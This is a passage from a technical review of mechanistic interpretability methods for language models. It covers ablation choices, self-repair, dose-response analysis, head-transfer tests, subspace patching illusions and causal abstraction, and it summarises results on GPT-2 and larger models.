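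Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could have done on the task without it. They score an ablation by how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. Any replacement that is independent of the input removes everything the component conveyed about that input. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the missing information cannot explain the difference, so they attribute it to spoofing. They therefore replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so they do at least as much damage. The same is true of a random replacement, because its expected damage is an average over constants. In practice, Li and Janson look for the best constant by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

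On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the measured damage depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. For the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, most of what those three methods measure on this task is spoofing. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as noising with a matched prompt, but noising is not a full removal in their sense, because the replacement keeps whatever the two prompts share.

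Optimal ablation is best read as giving a lower bound on a component's importance. It replaces the component's output with a constant fitted to the task, so a component that does the same job on every prompt in the task can score near zero. The constant may also be a value that the component never outputs but that happens to work well in the later layers.

### Null results and self-repair

A component may contribute to a network's output even if ablating it changes nothing, because another component may already do the same job, as in an OR gate. Later components may also change their output after the ablation and partly compensate for it. Researchers call this self-repair, and the Backup Name Mover Heads were an early example.

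In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how language models compensate for ablations during factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely next token. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy.

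Earlier work on self-repair had ablated whole layers on a single dataset of facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on text from the full training distribution, in models of several families and sizes. They still found self-repair, but it usually restored only part of the head's direct contribution to the output. The amount varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded that contribution.

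Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of repair after a head is removed. The first is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the transformer computes the logits. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to this step, which requires no change in what any later component writes. The second, which they called anti-erasure, involves small sets of neurons in late layers. These neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head has written, and they cancel less when the head is removed.

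### Ablation as a dose

Anti-erasure suggests that some apparent repair is only the end of an opposition that was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, develop this into a general account. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 2. A later neuron that makes up the other 1 could be either of these:

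| Neuron | Output when head adds 3 | Output when head adds 1.5 | Output when head adds 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, which switches on when the head is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterweight, which writes −1/3 of the head's output | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both neurons' outputs rise by 1 when the head goes from 3 to 0, so recording only this change is not enough to distinguish them. The intact network provides some evidence, and testing the head at values between 3 and 0 shows whether the neuron responds in proportion or at a threshold.

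Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

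They then set the core to a series of values between and beyond those it takes on the two statements. If a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement shown and $a(x')$ on its partner, then replacing it with a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint between them, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

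Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which goes past the false statement's value. On the false statement, it is a dose of 2, which doubles the neuron's signal that the statement is false. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but here it doesn't do so for either statement. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but for some pairs the dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from the same task has a roughly equal chance of leaving the signal alone or reversing it, which may account for some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

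At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of 81 units in later layers, mostly single neurons. They overwrote a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core shifted by the same rule, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution $E_r$ means that unit $r$ supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They fitted a straight line,

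$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a separate intercept for true and false statements and a shared slope.

The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays because these units pass on the core's signal. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. In Gemma, for example, one neuron opposed the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. The neuron opposed the core in both cases, but at −1 the core pointed to the wrong verdict, so opposing it helped the right one.

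LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, and rescaling by a positive number cannot turn opposition into support. The 4.5% is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it. They note that a deletion is more likely to shrink the stream and so give LayerNorm a larger effect.

They also applied the method to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with two Name Mover Heads, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in the next two layers, seven fitted a straight line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, so the largest response in this test was weaker suppression by that head. The next steepest slope was −0.127, and two of the heads labelled as backups had no measurable slope.

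There is good evidence that the response is continuous, but weaker evidence that this explains self-repair in general. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and real ablations often fall outside that range, as mean ablation of L9H6 did on 40% of prompt pairs. The predicted doses also lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might predict them as well as a straight line does. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and they acknowledge that a component could still have no influence until an ablation switches it on. A unit can also have a negative slope without opposing the answer. Several counterweights support the right verdict in the intact model and support it more when the core is weaker.

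The two readings give the same number for a necessity claim. In the example above, the logit difference falls by 2 whether the neuron is a backup or a counterweight, which correctly measures how much the behaviour loses when the rest of the network can respond. The readings differ about what the intact network was doing. If the neuron is a counterweight, the head and neuron together only ever contributed 2 to the logit difference, so nothing has been repaired.

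### Drops that reflect general damage

The opposite error is to treat any large drop as evidence that a component serves the behaviour. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited the simplest version of the experiment, which zeroes one head of GPT-2 small at a time, and found that the existing code did not remove a head. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, so it deleted part of the mixed output of all 12 heads.

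Huang compared this code with a corrected version that zeroes the slice before the multiplication. Both were tested on a copying task in which the prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The two versions' scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and none of the five highest-scoring heads were the same.

Accuracy can also hide damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang's comparison task was simple addition, on which the model scored 0.0%, so no ablation could lower its score. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems because it can rise or fall on either task.

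With that metric and the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

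This comparison rules out a lucky choice of heads, but it is easier to pass than it looks, because random sets were almost certain to score lower. Huang picked the heads with the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

The comparison with addition was a harder test. Removing the five heads did only 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to addition, so it did about two-thirds as much damage to a task the model cannot do. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and 27% of random sets matched it. The heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports a reproducible effect on copying but not a role specific to copying. Zero ablation may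 also have inflated the effect, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with averages or resampled values.

### Removing the induction heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested copying with groups of heads chosen from the model's weights rather than by their ablation effects. Without running any prompts, he scored how closely the directions each head writes to in the residual stream line up with the directions later heads read from. He then used the strongest connections to sort the heads of GPT-2 small into groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

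The prompts were 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Only copying can make the second block predictable, so the drop in prediction loss from the first block to the second measures how well the model copies. In the intact model, this drop was 12.40 nats. Wang fixed the heads' outputs at their averages because zeroing them can do extra damage. He compared each set of heads with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

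| Heads removed | Number | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) | Copying gain destroyed | Same for random sets, median | Same for random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11, a Previous Token Head | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other members of the group | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Group without the induction heads | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
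| Whole group | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the five induction heads reduces the gain far more than removing random heads from the same layers, and it barely affects performance on ordinary text. But nearly 40% of the gain remains without them. Most of that remainder depends on the other 25 heads, since removing all 30 leaves only about 5% of the gain.

Those 25 heads also show how a null result can mislead. Removing all 25 destroys 72.9% of the gain, but removing L4H11 alone destroys only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, which is less than the loss from removing one of the random sets. Either of the two smaller results alone would suggest that the heads are unimportant.

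Wang interprets this as redundancy, which is the natural reading for L4H11 and the other 24 heads. The relation between these 25 heads and the induction heads is less clear. The separate effects of the two sets add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% for the whole group, so the effects must overlap. L4H11 has the strongest connection into every induction head, so removing it may deprive them of their input. The knockouts cannot distinguish heads that copy independently from heads that supply input to the induction heads.

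In larger models, removing five heads can leave the mechanism almost intact. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five main induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, while removing the group of 47 heads that contains them destroyed 93.4%. Removing random sets of heads destroyed 2.0%.

The controls were less favourable in some of the other models. In GPT-2 large, the group contained 184 of the 720 heads. Removing it destroyed more than the entire gain, but random sets of the same size destroyed over 20%, and the loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, so the result must include a good deal of general damage. In GPT-Neo, random sets from outside the group destroyed 63.5% of the gain, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, and the random sets matched by layer had to reuse 222 of them. Those sets destroyed 90.5% of the gain,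 while random sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

None of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small is among Huang's top five heads, although both experiments tested copying in that model. Four of Huang's heads are in the first two layers, while the induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. The prompts and replacement values differ, so the results do not contradict each other. One plausible explanation is that zeroing an early head disturbs everything after it, which can do more damage than removing one of several heads that copy. Ranking heads by single-head ablation may therefore place general-purpose heads above the ones that carry out the behaviour.

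### The claim a controlled removal supports

Wang's result for the whole group in GPT-2 small supports a claim of this kind about repeated blocks of random tokens. Fixing the outputs of these 30 heads at their averages destroys 94.7% of the model's copying gain there, so the model needs something in those outputs that varies with the input. Random sets destroyed at most 4.9%, so it is unlikely that removing just any 30 heads from those layers would do the same. The loss of 0.51 nats on ordinary text shows that the heads also serve other purposes, so the claim should not call them copying heads.

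The claim applies to the 30 heads as a group and to this replacement value. It does not mean that each head is necessary, as the 1.9% for L4H11 shows. It also depends on code that alters only the named heads, a baseline score high enough to show a drop, and heads chosen without using the test results. Researchers who choose heads by their ablation effects, as Huang did, need separate data to confirm the effect and a second task to test whether it is specific to the first task.

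A null result from removing a component supports only the conclusion that the behaviour survives the loss when the rest of the network can respond. To show that the component contributes nothing in the intact network, a researcher would also have to remove its likely substitutes and measure how later components respond.

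## Transfer experiments and sufficiency

Ablation can show that a network depends on a head's output, but not what information that output carried. It could have been the answer, a signal used by a later head or a constant that later layers rely on. Researchers get more specific evidence by supplying the output where it is missing. They do this in four main ways, which differ in how much the rest of the network must still compute.

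| Design | What the researcher supplies | What the rest of the network provides | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | A component's clean activation, in a corrupted run | All other components, processing a closely matched prompt | The activation restores the answer when most other conditions are already right |
| Copying | A head's output from one prompt, in a different prompt | All other components, which may favour a different answer | The output has its effect in that second context |
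| Interchange intervention | The part of an activation along one direction or subspace | The remainder of the same activation, and all other components | The output responds to a change along that direction |
| Steering | A vector added to the residual stream | The state already there, and every later layer | Later layers can turn the vector into the behaviour |

In the first three designs, the supplied activation may carry an answer that earlier components computed, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example.

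### Function vectors and steering

Todd, Li and colleagues used both copying and steering in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Their prompts listed word pairs that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and ended with a new word. They averaged each head's output over the prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they took the ten heads that most raised the probability of the right answer and summed their average outputs to get what they call a function vector.

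When Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last token, accuracy on shuffled prompts rose from 39.1% to 90.8%, averaged over six tasks. On prompts with no demonstrations, it rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector lost most of its effect when added in late layers, and the researchers conclude that it triggers a computation that later layers carry out. The accuracy figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations. The vector is therefore sufficient to select a task that the model can already perform.

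In one test, GPT-J was given the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". It produced the antonym within five tokens 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

Steering alone is weak evidence that a network normally uses a direction. A researcher can scale an added vector to any size, whereas the change made by an interchange is never larger than the difference between two activations the network produced. Function vectors have better support than most steering vectors because researchers build them from the outputs of particular attention heads in ordinary runs.

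### Four kinds of evidence for one head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass the usual tests also carry a computation that works in another prompt. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). It covered five families of short questions, about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence:

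1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the head damages answers in one family more than in the others.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
3. **Reversal.** After an ablation, restoring the head's own clean output repairs the damage.
4. **Transfer.** The head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation makes a second prompt's answer follow that computation.

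There were 18 combinations of model and family, counting a control family of factual questions. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly affected one family most. A classifier given the outputs of five selected heads identified the family with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.

Restoring an ablated head's output at every token undoes the ablation, so it always recovers the original behavior. Quirke therefore restored the output only at the prompt tokens or only at the answer tokens. If restoring it at the prompt tokens is enough to recover the behavior, the model needs the head before it starts to answer, and the head might carry the requested operation.

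In the transfer test, Quirke copied a head's output between matched prompts, such as from "which is the largest?" to "which is the smallest?" with the same candidate numbers. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 9, and the copied output raises the score of 9. The head may have carried over either "largest" or "9". The same-answer control uses a source prompt that has the same answer but requires a different computation. If the score of 9 rises as much, the effect is not specific to "largest". A same-computation control keeps the operation and changes other features of the prompt, so an equal effect suggests that the head carries general context.

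The table shows the heads and sets of heads that Quirke considered for transfer. Repair is the share of the ablation damage undone at prompt tokens. The last column is the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer, in nats.

| Model and family | Head | Repair | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the same-computation control |
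| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | Controls had a similar effect |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | Controls had a similar effect |
| Qwen, arithmetic | L23H12 | 0.02 | Not applicable, because the head acts at answer tokens |

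All eight candidates with good repair at prompt tokens failed to transfer. L0H0 is the most misleading case. Zeroing the five selected heads, of which L0H0 is the leading one, reduced performance by 1.875 nats on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other family. Copying L0H0's output from an addition question into a subtraction question substantially raised the score of the source's answer. The controls count against interpreting this as a transfer of addition, because a source with the same computation as the target had a larger effect, and the scores of answers in the wrong format also rose. L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head receives only token embeddings, so its output probably carries information about the source's words in general.

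The same-answer control mattered most for a subspace of another Qwen head, L14H15, which responds to ordered comparisons. Injecting its signal into a later layer raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222 nats, and larger doses had larger effects. But sources in the same-answer control could produce about the same increase. The injection also changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

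The results show that a head can be necessary, carry readable information and repair its own ablation without transferring a computation. They are weaker evidence that these heads carry no portable operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and the head results lack confidence intervals. For some heads, the classifier could read the family but hardly the operation. On L25H12 it distinguished "before" from "after" with an accuracy of 0.56, where chance is about 0.5, so a failure to transfer "before" is unsurprising. The test is also demanding, because a single head must change the output while every other component is still processing a prompt that explicitly requests something else.

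Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt asked for the opposite. This differs from the antonym result in GPT-J, so whether a vector can override an instruction seems to depend on the model or the task. Quirke also trained a small transformer three times on addition and subtraction. In one run, the model developed a compact state for the operation, and adding a vector switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best control vector of equal size. Neither check moved one head's output into a prompt with a competing instruction, so the method might still miss a portable state in that setting.

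### Symbolic heads that pass both tests

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports heads in Llama3-70B that are both necessary and sufficient. The model saw two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third. The examples used arbitrary words so that the model could not rely on familiar associations. It got 95% right.

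Yang and colleagues describe three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers replace each word with its role in the pattern, A or B. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict the next role. Retrieval heads in later layers find the word with that role.

To find the first two types, they copied head outputs between prompts like these, shown here with one example instead of two:

| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
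|---|---|---|
| fig lamp fig, oak drum … | ABA | oak |
| lamp fig fig, drum oak … | ABB | oak |

Both prompts have the answer "oak", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head carries the role, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should favour "drum", which is not the answer to either prompt. If the head carries the word, "oak" should stay ahead. The design therefore has a built-in same-answer control. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far the copied output shifted the logits from "oak" towards "drum", and a small share of the heads scored high. To identify retrieval heads, they used prompts with the same rule but different answers, so the copied output could carry the word itself.

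They then ablated heads in order of their scores on 20 new prompts. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to near zero for each type of head. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each original head, and had to ablate almost all heads to get a comparable drop. This shows that removing just any heads from those layers would not do the same damage. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control, because the lowest-scoring heads had the least measured effect on the task. Testing a second task would also have shown whether the damage was specific to this one.

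Yang and colleagues use "causally sufficient" to mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the model's responses predictably. This claim is modest because every other component is active, the prompts contain the same words, and a shift in logits need not change the answer. The similarity between head outputs also showed that the first two types of head retain some information about the particular words, so the roles they carry are not fully abstract.

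Yang and colleagues' result probably differs from Quirke's partly because they chose the heads differently. They searched the whole model for heads whose output transfers and then tested whether those heads are necessary, whereas Quirke started with necessary heads and tested whether they transfer. The scores for symbolic induction heads also have a correlation of 0.82 with the scores for heads that produce function vectors. Language models do contain transferable states, but ablation is not a reliable way to find them.

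### Removal and knock-in on clinical notes

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) measured necessity and sufficiency separately for the same sets of heads. The model, Qwen3-14B, read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. The first letter roughly indicates the clinical area, which Saha Roy calls the chapter.

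Saha Roy measured necessity by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over the note and recording the fraction of the model's preference for its chosen letter that disappeared. A value above 1 means the preference reversed. Saha Roy measured sufficiency with a knock-in test, copying the outputs into another patient's note at a point where the model had chosen a different letter. The score is 0 if none of the original preference returns and 1 if the set restores as much of it as all 1,600 heads do. The bottom sets contain the heads with the least importance specific to this decision.

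| Heads in set | Necessity: top | Random | Bottom | Knock-in: top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Eight heads do well on both tests, although the second note favoured a different letter by a median of 8.7 nats. Both tests are useful because their results can differ for larger sets. Removing the bottom 100 heads does almost as much damage as removing the top 100, but copying them into another note works against the original choice. Saha Roy explains that the large bottom sets include heads with strong general effects. Those heads count as necessary for the letter, but they do not favour it over others.

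In the knock-in test, Saha Roy also inserted the original token at the position where the model makes the choice, so the second note does not supply everything else. The copied outputs also include the results of earlier layers' processing of the first patient's note. The highest-ranked head, L39H38, is in the last layer, so it may largely deliver a choice that other components have made. The test therefore shows that a small set of heads can carry a decision into another patient's note, but not whether they carry the reasons for it. It would be easier to pass than Quirke's test, where an output that carried only the answer would fail. The knock-in test also concerns the model's own choices, which were often wrong according to the hospital's records.

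### Directions that use a dormant route

An interchange intervention on a subspace makes a narrower claim than copying a head, because it replaces only part of an activation. For a direction given by a unit vector $v$, the activation $h_B$ in the run on prompt B becomes

$$h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v,$$

so it takes its value along $v$ from prompt A and keeps everything else from B. Researchers often learn $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until the swap produces the desired output.

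In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a swap can succeed through a route the network does not otherwise use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second coordinate, but it is 0 on both prompts. They call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

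| Activation in the run on B | Coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation copied from A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Swap along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Copying every coordinate from one prompt's activation to the other's leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only the component along the diagonal changes it. That component differs between the prompts because of the disconnected coordinate, and swapping it changes the output by altering the dormant one.

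MLP layers are a likely place for this, because their hidden activations have many directions that never reach the output. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping activations along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares this with patching the whole MLP layer, which raised the logit difference by 8%.

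Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had tested for one by removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checking whether the effect survived. Wu and colleagues applied the test to Makelov's own toy network, which turns an input $x$ into three activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal. Replacing its value in a run on input 1 with its value from input 5 gives the correct output of 5, but the same swap gives only 1.8 after the removal. A direction that both sides consider sound therefore fails the test.

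That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov's code does, would make the discrepancy worse. In this example, a swap along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. Starting from the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction and both starting directions reduce to it. The toy network therefore cannot show that the rescaled test rejects sound directions or detects illusory ones.

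Wu and colleagues' more general argument does not depend on this example. Real inputs vary an activation along many directions, and nothing prevents some of these from being directions that later weights ignore. A sound representation will usually include some of these ignored directions. Wu and colleagues regard the resulting effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should find.

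Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. After swaps along the MLP directions, the model gave the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although its accuracy on the ordinary task is 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. The 4.2% is compatible with the 46.7% reduction in logit difference, because reducing the difference by about half usually leaves the right name ahead.

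The two groups agree that swapping the subspace can have an effect that swapping the whole activation does not. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two subspaces might instead both carry the information and cancel each other out, but they find this implausible as an account of so many layers. Either way, the layer as a whole passes on almost nothing about name order, so the subspace swap is poor evidence that the network gets that information from this layer.

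### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz generalised the comparison with whole-activation patching. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations, and let $w$ describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. If the output is roughly linear over that range, the effect of a swap along $d$ is

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta),$$

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, $w^\top \Delta$. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

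For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole activation because copying along it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. It does not represent the difference between the prompts better than $\Delta$ does. With $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole activation has no effect and copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is Makelov's case.

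When all pairs of prompts share one $w$, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average change in the activation. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7° at the last state before the output. The best single direction there would have about 3.3 times the effect of the entire state.

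Standard DAS reaches much of that maximum because its training objective rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on up to 90 tasks. At the last state, where copying the whole state reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, copying only the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions to match the whole state's effect, the result was typically within 3% of it. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective.

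They found the same pattern in six small models. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other region of the sentence. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect of changing the prompt.

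They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside every learned effect, and not treating a larger learned effect as stronger evidence that a site carries the information. The comparison does not show whether the learned direction is the right one, because a well-supported direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction on the indirect object task, in the residual stream, and supported it with separate tests of how the model uses it. It lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation.

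### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction requires more than a change in the output. The researcher writes down a small algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. Swapping a part's activations between two runs should then change the network's answer exactly as swapping the matching variable's value changes the algorithm's answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps for which the two answers agree.

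On the indirect object task, one variable could be whether the correct name comes first or second in the prompt. Suppose the first prompt mentions John and then Mary, with Mary as the answer, and the second mentions Alice and then Bob, with Alice as the answer. Copying the second run's value into the first run should produce "John", the first name in the first prompt. A component that only carries a finished answer will fail this test, because neither run produces "John" on its own.

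Wu and colleagues take a score of 100% to show that the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested. Lower scores are common and harder to interpret. In their study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, accuracy was around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

A high score can still include effects that the network would not produce by itself. At more than half of the sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess, the learned direction was also significantly more accurate than the whole activation.

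A deeper objection is that the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how a researcher may translate between activations and the algorithm's variables, although most studies use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. A flexible enough map can read the input's details from the activation, calculate the variable itself, and write back whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer.

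Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result but assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. A successful match is therefore evidence about the network only if we also assume something about how it stores information. A linear restriction also does not remove the excess, since a single direction can produce it. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that site, but they leave open how to build this condition into the theory.

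## Why two separate effects do not make a path

Suppose that removing head A damages a behaviour and that supplying representation R restores it. These two results do not show that A acts through R. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from July 2026, gives general support to inferring a path from such results. It holds that a sufficiency test and a necessity test, each compared with randomly chosen components, together establish causal mediation. With the right kind of replacement, the two tests can show that a component carries the input's effect, but they cannot show that one part of a network acts through another.

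### What the two tests can establish

The paper's evidence for sufficiency comes from an image classifier. The researchers took the eight filters most associated with a class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. The classifier switched to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Multiplying by such large factors is a form of steering, so the result is weak evidence that the filters' ordinary output carries the image's effect on the label. The researchers acknowledge that their tests do not trace causal paths or rule out several mediators, and they do not claim that individual heads in GPT-2 are mediators.

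The argument is much stronger when the replacement comes from another input. Suppose a researcher changes only the input, component M takes a new value, and putting that value into the clean run changes the answer. The input caused the change in M, and the same change in M altered the output. M therefore carries at least part of the input's effect on that pair of prompts, and no further experiment is needed to show it.

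Replaying a later part of the network means giving it the value it took after an earlier change, while everything else stays unedited. Freezing it means holding it at its unedited value while the earlier change goes ahead. When the earlier change is to the input, noising the later part, M, is a replay, because M takes its value from the corrupted input in an otherwise clean run. Denoising M is a freeze, because M keeps its clean value while everything else switches to the corrupted input.

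Patching A and then R in this way shows that the input acts through each of them, but not that A acts through R. Noising A can change R, but the output alone does not show whether R changed or whether that change mattered. Showing that A acts through R requires replaying and freezing R in experiments where A is what changes.

### A necessary head that carries no difference

Even the claim about the input fails if the researcher ablates a component with zeros. Suppose head H outputs 1 on every input, R is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is $5HR$. Zeroing H lowers the clean output from 5 to 0, so H is necessary in the ablation sense, and restoring H's own output brings the result back to 5. But H outputs 1 on both inputs, so it carries none of the difference between them, and noising or denoising it has no effect.

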